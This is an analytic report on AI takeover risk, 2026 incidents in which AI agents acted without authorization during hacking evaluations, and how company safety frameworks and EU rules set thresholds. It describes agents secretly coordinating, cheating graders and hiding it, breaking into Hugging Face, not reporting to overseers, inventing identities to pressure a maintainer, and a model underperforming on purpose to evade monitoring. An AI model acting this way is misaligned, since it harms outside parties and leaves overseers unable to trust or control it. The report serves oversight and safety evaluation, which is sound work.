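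According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone result on the same problem while rumors of the AI proof circulated. Their result makes it less likely that the problem was wholly beyond human reach, but the AI's construction is still new.

Moshkovitz's remark counts against the idea that training on checkable tasks only teaches models to recombine known methods. It is much weaker evidence about strategic judgment, because a proof has no opponent who changes plans, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time. A strategist dealing with a foreign government could not keep trying after a thousand bad ideas. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that training on checkable tasks produces general judgment. It would expect a new construction 80% of the time if that is true and 60% of the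 time if it is not. The proof would then raise its estimate that such training produces general judgment to 57%.

Choosing what to prove is closer to judgment than proving it. After the announcement of Astra's results, OpenAI's Noam Brown said that the model was not building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting conjectures, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. He added that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success so far. Greenblatt told Dwarkesh that AI had begun to produce very modest new theory, and that he saw a continuum from there to founding a field such as group theory. Mathematicians organizing their own research around conjectures posed by an AI would be much better evidence of judgment than another proof, but that evidence would take years to appear.

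The proofs indirectly support the narrow-skill view. If search and checking can produce ideas that seemed to need deep insight, then an AI with little judgment may be able to do more of AI research. Greenblatt thinks this approach suits machine learning even better than mathematics, partly because the important ideas in machine learning are shallower. He still expects AI to need good intuition about the details of experiments, which it would not learn from a proof checker.

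### What the 2026 incidents show about coordination and persistence

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people or organizations during hacking tests without being told to. These cases are the best available evidence of how AI agents that are skilled at hacking but have uncertain judgment behave outside a simulation.

OpenAI's agents showed by far the most coordination. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at the company on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, and describe what they learned in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of supposedly isolated agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent whose budget was running out passed its notes to another with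 a much larger budget. While the second agent was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Agents set up rules for claiming tasks and vetoing actions, and some risked failing their own tests to get information for the group. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, even with a very long run.

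According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered reporting this to OpenAI, and the investigators found none that did. The incident doesn't address Dwarkesh's doubt that AIs from rival companies would join one uprising, because all the agents came from OpenAI and about 95% ran the same internal model. It does show that copies of one model can organize without anyone planning it.

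The behavior also came back after a partial fix. On July 6, OpenAI replaced the system that earlier agents had misused to leave each other messages, which erased everything they had written. It restarted its experiments the next day, and by the evening of July 8 new agents had built another message board, apparently without knowing about the old one. Deleting the agents' records gave little protection because the same training and obstacles produced the same behavior again.

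Elsewhere, agents mostly worked alone. Anthropic found no coordination in its four cases, which involved seven runs of about 10 to 34 hours of active work each. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of its 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Large-scale coordination may require many copies stuck on similar problems with a channel between them, conditions that OpenAI had provided by accident.

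All three organizations observed persistent agents. One of Anthropic's models tried to find money for a phone number it needed to register an account, failed, and found a way to register without one. The agent in AISI's most serious case invented several identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, and considered creating another when somebody challenged it. But persistence at a task is different from keeping a copy running for weeks while defenders hunt for it, and none of the agents had to do that.

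### What the incidents show about judgment

Within hours, OpenAI's agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task in the test without solving it. They then spent days trying to disguise the cheating because they believed that the grader would read the record of their work and disqualify them. The grader did not read it, so they could have had full marks by handing in the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the inspection they expected.

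The belief was reasonable at first, since the published test does use a second AI to check how a model got its answer. The agents also had trouble testing the belief, because a run ended once an agent submitted its work. Some devised ways to send information back after they had finished, but the group never discovered its error. Hundreds of technically brilliant agents therefore built several days of research on one false assumption, without being able to check their results. Someone who holds the judgment view would expect this.

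The agents also made smaller mistakes. One announced a risky action and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Others confidently predicted when their systems would restart and soon turned out to be wrong. When Hugging Face revoked the agents' access, one assumed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. But the agents divided up work sensibly, and at least once, a team handled a missing member with care.

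The investigation provided evidence of poor judgment in GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of computing on the model to analyze records too long for people to read. The model produced well over a thousand pages, often missed the most important findings, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was studying. The investigators think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, and they warn that the model's summaries may exaggerate how impressive the agents' coordination was.

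Anthropic's cases show why bad decisions don't always mean a lack of ability. One model spent a long time testing whether it was on the real internet and decided it was inside a complete replica. Another attacked a real company because the company had the same name as the fictional target. Anthropic describes two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. When it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, without the history of the task, they were much more likely to recognize a real system. The model could evidently judge the evidence better than it did while pursuing its goal. A tester who recorded the incident as a failure of ability would underrate what the model could do if it had a reason to be careful.

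These observations are better evidence about the gap between skills than about what takeover needs. The agents were trying to pass a test, so their mistakes do not show that an equally skilled AI would fail to keep power if it tried. The incidents are also not independent, because they all took place in hacking tests with some safeguards off, and many of the agents faced tasks that were impossible or wrongly set up. A developer should count them as one or two observations at most.

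### Two readings of containment

People regained control in every case. Someone who holds the judgment view can say the agents had extraordinary technical skill and still lost everything they had gained once people responded. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article about military uses, describes AISI's case as unauthorized activity followed by containment, far short of an irreversible loss of control. In SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, a security specialist points out that the agents' speed and coordination were new, but that they relied on weaknesses human attackers exploit every day. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

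The same facts can support the narrow-skill view. The agents were not trying to stay. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents' control, rather than a lack of budget, ended many of their runs at once on July 12, including those of the main coordinators. Nobody knows what the agents would have achieved if those runs had continued. AISI says that in several of its cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers who studied the OpenAI case think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

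Containment barely helps decide between the views because people on both sides expected it. Hardly anyone thought that the models of July 2026 could take over. If containment had a 95% chance on the narrow-skill view and a 98% chance on its rivals, observing it would lower the probability of the narrow-skill view from 30% to about 29%. An attack that people could not stop would have been much more informative.

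A developer can learn more from these cases by recording how long it takes to detect and stop unauthorized actions. The Eurasia Review article proposes that control has failed when the people responsible cannot stop such actions soon enough to prevent unacceptable harm. By that standard, the three days before anyone noticed the agents' activity count as well as the hour AISI needed to stop its runs. If the time to detection grows with each model generation even as defenders improve, technical skill is growing faster than people's ability to respond, whereas a shrinking time means that containment is not just luck.

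### Dividing the testing effort

A test is worth running if it warns of danger in time or changes a decision, and many interesting tests do neither. In the earlier example, the undecided tester would take a precaution whose burden is a tenth of the loss it averts, and would stop only if the weight on the narrow-skill view fell from 30% to below about 15%. An exercise that could move the weight to 63% or 17% would not change that decision. The exercise with overwhelming tools would take about the same effort but could move the weight to 8%, so it might be worth running.

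Suppose a developer divides its yearly testing budget into ten equal units. For each kind of test, it estimates the chance that the first unit would change a decision, either by producing a warning or by shifting the weight it gives each view. Each further unit on the same test is 60% as likely to change a decision as the one before, because the easiest lessons come first. The developer assigns each unit in turn to the test where it is most likely to change a decision.

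| Test | Chance that the first unit changes a decision | Units | What the result could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI research inside the company | 20% | 3 | Whether to slow automated research or start preparing costly safeguards |
| Replication and persistence against human defenders | 16% | 2 | Limits on network access and internal use |
| The same judgment tests on every model generation | 14% | 2 | How far a hacking score can stand in for judgment |
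| Investigation of incidents | 10% | 1 | Monitoring, and training that rewards cheating |
| Exercises with human teams | 8% | 1 | The weights on the three hypotheses |
| Upkeep of hacking and coding tests | 8% | 1 | When to warn others to strengthen their defenses |

The three units of testing for AI research have chances of 20%, 12% and 7.2% of changing a decision. A fourth would have a 4.3% chance, which is worse than the 6% for a second unit on incidents. These percentages are illustrative, and comparing them directly assumes that every changed decision is equally valuable. A developer that expects one decision to avert twice as much harm as another should double the percentage for the test that informs the more valuable decision.

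The disagreement has little effect on how the ten units of testing effort are divided. Someone who holds the narrow-skill view might halve the figure for judgment tests to 7%, which would move one unit from judgment tests to incidents. Someone who holds the judgment view might double it to 28%, which would move one unit from AI research to judgment tests. This result assumes that each extra unit put into a test yields less than the one before. Otherwise, all ten units would go to the test with the highest figure, and the disagreement would matter a great deal.

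Hacking and coding get only one unit, although they have the best tests, because leading models have already reached the top of many of them and another high score would not be surprising. That unit is for continuing the series and noticing when openly released models catch up. Judgment tests get two units despite their small samples, because the gap is useful only when tracked over a long series, and a developer that starts late cannot go back and test models it has retired.

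Tests also carry risks that don't appear in a budget. The 2026 incidents happened inside evaluations, and the most realistic tests gave agents the most opportunity to do harm. A replication test against human defenders would give them more opportunity than most tests. Part of its two units should therefore go to isolating the test and monitoring it live. AISI had not used purpose-built monitoring to watch its tests live. If the developer cannot provide these safeguards, it should run a less realistic test and accept a weaker result.

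### When to revise the division

The developer should repeat the calculation for every new model generation, and sooner if an event would change the percentages a great deal. The clearest case would be an AI that kept its access for weeks while capable defenders tried to remove it. The replication tests could then add little further warning, and their units would be more useful in detection and incident work. The developer should also recalculate if a test reaches its ceiling or a company starts training on it.

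The developer might also reallocate testing effort after seeing how the gap between checkable skills and judgment changed over two generations of models. If the gap stayed constant, a checkable score would become a fair estimate of judgment, and the developer could move one unit of effort away from the judgment tests. If it narrowed quickly, the developer would need harder judgment tests, closer to the level it feared, and should pay for them before scores reached that level. If it widened, the question of what takeover needs would become more important, because AI would have one skill without the other for longer. Exercises with human teams would then deserve a second unit.

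A clear result can also make a test less worth repeating. If novices with overwhelming tools lost ten exercises in a row under several sets of referees, we would learn little from an eleventh. A test that has changed no decision for two generations of models should lose its funding unless it is the only source of warning for one route to takeover.

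## What company frameworks and regulators test, and what they leave out

A test result matters only if someone has agreed to act on it. The leading AI companies record such agreements in safety frameworks, public documents that list the abilities they test for, the levels at which they will act and the safeguards they will then use. The companies write these documents themselves, though rules in California and the European Union now influence what goes into them. The frameworks differ mainly in which skills can trigger action and in what a company does about a risk it cannot measure.

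### Making measurability a condition

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company closely tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. The risk is plausible, meaning that someone can explain how the ability would lead to severe harm.
2. It is measurable, meaning that OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. It is severe. OpenAI draws the line at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
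4. It is new, in that people could not already cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
5. The harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: making biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model generally needs safeguards before release if it reaches High, and during development as well if it reaches Critical.

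Strategic judgment fails the second criterion, however dangerous it might be, because no existing test closely tracks the harm it could do. The nearest entry in the framework is "long-range autonomy," the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions, such as a major cyberattack, without human direction and with deception where necessary. OpenAI lists this as a research category, along with replication, sandbagging and undermining safeguards. It promises to study these abilities and develop better tests, but sets no levels for them. Long-range autonomy matters mainly once a model reaches High or Critical in a tracked area, when OpenAI must also report on its safeguards against the model acting on its own. A model that was excellent at strategy but mediocre at hacking, biology and AI research would not reach either level.

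The measurability criterion has a practical justification, because staff cannot apply a threshold if nobody knows which result would cross it, and an unusable rule may give false comfort. But applying the criterion means treating the lack of a test as a reason for less caution. It also weakens a company's incentive to develop a test, since a working test would bring a new threshold that might delay the company's releases.

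OpenAI also tracked persuasion until April 2025 (Goldman and Kahn, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025). It argued that many of the problems persuasion raises need society-wide remedies and that persuasion does not fit its definition of severe harm. It now relies on rules for its models' behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

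OpenAI's definition of harm explains this omission better than a lack of tests, which is unlikely to be the main reason because persuasion is the best-measured part of strategic judgment. The definition covers deaths, injuries and financial losses, and an AI that gained authority by giving officials good advice might cause none of these for years. Each step would also look reversible until the officials could no longer manage without the AI. A slow loss of control through trust would therefore not count as severe or irremediable until it was nearly complete.

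OpenAI's choice is easier to defend for mass persuasion. The eight-week chatbot experiment and the campaign that texted American voters both suggest that models have little effect on people who have not chosen to listen. An influence campaign is also easier to detect once it is under way than to predict from a test. But monitoring after release would come too late if a model persuaded OpenAI's own staff to switch off its safeguards, which is the case that worried Karnofsky.

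### The decision about Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI has not promised to act on similar uncertainty about abilities it does not track.

A model meets the Critical definition if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also meets the definition if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal. Devising strategies comes closest to strategic judgment of anything in the tracked categories, although a clever attack on a network is still far easier than holding on to power for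 years.

On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. The evidence mostly concerned exploits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that experts had Astra attack a widely used browser without giving it ideas. In 29 hours, Astra built a working attack against a version that turned out to lack some protections. It then took 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular, the outside security firm, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

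OpenAI did not specify which part of the definition Astra had met, but this evidence fits the part about exploits much better. The company therefore raised its highest hacking alarm without finding out how good Astra was at strategy. On the narrow-skill view, the alarm came at about the right time. On the judgment view, OpenAI now has no higher hacking level to distinguish Astra from a later model with the same technical skill but much better judgment.

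OpenAI had less of a plan for what to do next. In 2025 it had committed to halting further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it had expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, OpenAI conceded that it needed an approach beyond the framework and promised to update the framework. It had paused one kind of training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and was still holding back its largest planned run, while smaller runs continued. It restarted a large run on August 28 and released Astra on September 3, still using the 2025 definitions.

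A critic could object that OpenAI wrote the missing safety standard and then judged that Astra met it, all in less than four weeks. In OpenAI's defense, the company delayed both training and release as a precaution, and its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. In tests modeled on the Hugging Face break-in, Astra never targeted the surrounding systems, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 56% of them.

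But OpenAI also found that Astra controls what it reveals in its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without getting caught. These abilities make good behavior in tests less reassuring and weaken one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on for the release.

### Thresholds for manipulation and loss of control

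OpenAI covers some of the missing risks in a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which it wrote to meet California's law on advanced AI and the EU's Code of Practice. The bar for severe harm is much lower here, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI describes three tiers for loss of control:

- **Tier 1:** The model reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of human experts. It deceives people only in narrow situations and with heavy prompting.
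- **Tier 2:** It roughly matches an expert on long, complex work, and can reliably evade many kinds of monitoring, including monitoring of its reasoning.
- **Tier 3:** It outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and hides its actions well enough that monitoring cannot rule out an escape from human control. For example, it can gain resources and expand while people actively try to stop it.

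OpenAI comes closest to describing strategic judgment in its Tier 3 example, which includes opponents who respond. However, it calls the tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement, and it attaches no test scores to them. Tiers 2 and 3 also combine competence with stealth, so it is unclear where to place a model that has much more of one than the other. OpenAI defines no tiers for harmful manipulation, and it considers monitoring after release a better remedy than testing beforehand.

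The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Developers who use it must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It also lists long-term planning and strategizing among the abilities they should consider. European regulators have thus included risks that OpenAI's criteria leave out, but they also want measurable tiers and leave developers to work out how to measure the risks. OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation, which suggests that a legal duty to assess a risk does not by itself produce a usable test.

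Google DeepMind (2025) went further and added a "critical capability level" for manipulation. A model reaches this level if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behavior substantially and systematically in high-stakes settings, likely causing severe harm. The company also has an exploratory threshold for *instrumental reasoning*, which a model reaches when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out the model undermining human control. In April 2026, the company added "tracked capability levels" in some areas.

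Neither threshold covers the whole problem. The manipulation threshold concerns people misusing a model, but in the persuasion route to takeover the AI acts for itself. The instrumental-reasoning threshold does concern the AI's own actions, but it focuses on stealth, which is only a small part of strategic judgment. An AI may not need to hide anything if officials willingly let it make decisions.

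One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 2026) addresses loss of control. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals on their own and conceal what they are doing. A system crosses the threshold when it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to apply first to AI used inside AI companies, which could tamper with its successors' training or with evidence about their safety.

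This threshold is useful when a skill cannot be measured because it depends partly on what people have handed over to the models. Even if a company doesn't know how cunning its models are, it can list the systems they are able to change. The threshold also requires only moderate ability, so Anthropic would not have to wait for a superb strategist. Its weakness is that once a model crosses it, Anthropic promises only to publish reports describing the model's abilities, inclinations, monitoring and overall risk. Stronger measures, such as limiting each model's access and testing whether it could commit sabotage unnoticed, are industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic expects to meet but does not guarantee it will.

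### Thresholds for the pace of AI research

Anthropic's other threshold that bears directly on takeover covers automated research in fields where rapid progress could upset the global balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only AI research. It reasons that this work probably suits current models, is "more tractable to assess" than work in other fields, and could bring on all the other dangers sooner. Both Anthropic and OpenAI give most of their attention to skills that can be checked, though OpenAI uses measurability to decide whether to track a risk at all, and Anthropic uses it to decide where to start.

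Anthropic considers the threshold crossed if either of two things happens:

1. Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
2. AI progress reaches double the pace that Anthropic would expect, and double the fastest sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to steepen further.

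Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one, and doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve that. If better methods and more computing power together have the same effect in a normal year as a 9-fold increase in computing power, two years of progress would have an 81-fold effect (9²). Anthropic would then look for roughly an 81-fold gain in a single year.

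Anthropic has clarified this definition twice in 2026. In April, it said it meant the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity. In July, it ruled out cases where progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic says these changes express what it meant all along, and a steady pace does give less reason to expect a runaway acceleration. But both clarifications excluded cases that a reader might otherwise have counted, at a time when the company's models were getting closer to the threshold. They also do little to help detect the careless-development route, where the danger comes from AI doing research that people no longer understand. That could happen at a steady pace, and only the condition about replacing staff might detect it.

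METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which is at the threshold, with wide uncertainty in both directions. A more precise measurement would not determine whether Anthropic has crossed it, because the company must also judge how much of the increase came from automation and whether the increase will continue.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is much higher. A model reaches it if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it sustains, for several months, a pace at which each new generation of models takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI's example is an advance as large as the one from its o1 model to its o3 model, made in four weeks. If "several months" means three, about three such generations could appear before the second condition was met. By then, the newest model might be far more dangerous than the one that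 first sped up the research.

OpenAI acknowledges that this is a lagging indicator and offers the superhuman research scientist as the leading one. But recognizing a superhuman scientist requires judging research taste, which testers find hard to measure. The lagging indicator is also less precise than "one fifth" suggests, because the result depends on how a generation is measured. The sevenfold faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss would meet the threshold if generations were measured by loss, but broader indexes show no such jump. Two careful people could therefore disagree about whether the same company had come close to the threshold.

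The High level is supposed to give earlier warning. A model reaches it when its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. In September, Astra solved 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, and OpenAI rated it below High. In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra at High, and Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gave the company credit for admitting this. But OpenAI's only specific requirement for High self-improvement is tighter security, which would make the model harder to steal but do little to ensure that AI-run research was careful.

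### Replacing fixed scores with arguments

Anthropic's 2023 policy relied more on fixed rules, such as keeping a sixfold safety buffer and using 1% of a model's computing power for elicitation. In 2024, Anthropic dropped these rules and decided instead to use the best evidence available at the time to argue that each model was far enough from a threshold. It explained that its best tests changed too often to fix in advance, and that the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise buffer.

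In February, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI research threshold it used at the time, but that confidently ruling this out required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like," so it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Later that month, it rewrote its whole policy around *Risk Reports*, which it publishes every three to six months. Each must cover the main threats, the evidence about the models, the safeguards, the remaining risk and why the benefits justify it. OpenAI has since moved in the same direction. By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it had introduced safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use) and held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

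Arguments have an advantage over scores when a skill cannot be checked. A 50-item test of strategic judgment may prove very little, but a report can combine it with incidents, expert opinions and a list of what the model can access. An argument can also put the burden of proof on the developer. If Anthropic has to make a strong case that its models will not commit sabotage, the lack of a good test of judgment weakens that case, whereas under OpenAI's criteria the same lack removes judgment from the tracked list.

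Fixed scores are also less objective than they look. OpenAI used a survey of 14 outside experts to help set provisional thresholds for three new biology tests, and described all three thresholds as difficult to set. On an older test with a threshold of 80%, Astra scored 63%. OpenAI then counted every refusal as a right answer, which raised the score to 90%, and treated the model as having crossed the threshold. This was a sensible precaution, but it relied on judgment. OpenAI retired another test partly because some early versions of the model had used a variable's name to work out how many right answers to expect.

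The objection to relying on arguments is that the developer decides whether its own argument is good enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy make the final decision on each Risk Report. Outside review is mandatory only if a report covers a model over the AI research threshold and leaves out information that outsiders would need to assess the risk. The company decides whether a model is over the threshold. The trust that helps govern Anthropic can also request a review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and must be free to publish their disagreements, but they cannot stop a release.

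Fixed rules make some failures easier to see. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, had not designed one set of tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and had left basic elicitation techniques out of others. Nobody could have listed such failures if the policy had only called for a persuasive case. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment is, and thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate.

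When OpenAI paused work on Astra, the security specialist John Strand argued that AI companies cannot be trusted to police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*. He pointed out that the companies had warned others about the need for safeguards more than a year earlier but had not adopted them. The Astra decision is mixed evidence for his view, because OpenAI delayed a valuable product on the basis of its own tests, but the strongest measures came after its agents had broken into another company.

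Competition makes self-assessment harder to rely on. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It must announce the change, remain more protective than the rival and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic promises to delay development if it has a clear lead in highly capable models, or if its rivals all have strong safeguards and it does not. It makes no such promise in a close race against careless rivals, because it argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. That may be correct, but the commitments are still weakest when an AI is most likely to reach a dangerous level before anyone is ready.

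A developer could keep some of the advantages of both approaches. It would have to write a report once a model reached a fixed score on a checkable test, and people outside the company would judge whether the report was good enough. The score would not have to measure strategic judgment, because it would only trigger the report. This would still fail if strategic judgment alone were enough for takeover, so the developer would also need a trigger based on access, like the one in Anthropic's threshold for sabotage.

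The table compares how the current documents treat the main skills in the disagreement.

| Document | Hacking | AI research | Replication | Persuasion | Strategic judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Two thresholds | Two thresholds | Under study, no threshold | Removed in 2025 | Only through new attack strategies; long-range autonomy is under study |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Three tiers | Part of the loss-of-control tiers | Touched on in the top loss-of-control tier | Named, but no tiers | Partly in the top loss-of-control tier, which is exploratory |
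| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No separate threshold | One threshold | No separate threshold | No separate threshold | Indirectly, through access, reliance and concealment |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Critical threshold | Critical thresholds | No critical threshold | Critical threshold for misuse | Exploratory threshold for awareness and stealth |
| EU Code of Practice | Named risk | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control | Named risk | An ability to consider, with no set level |
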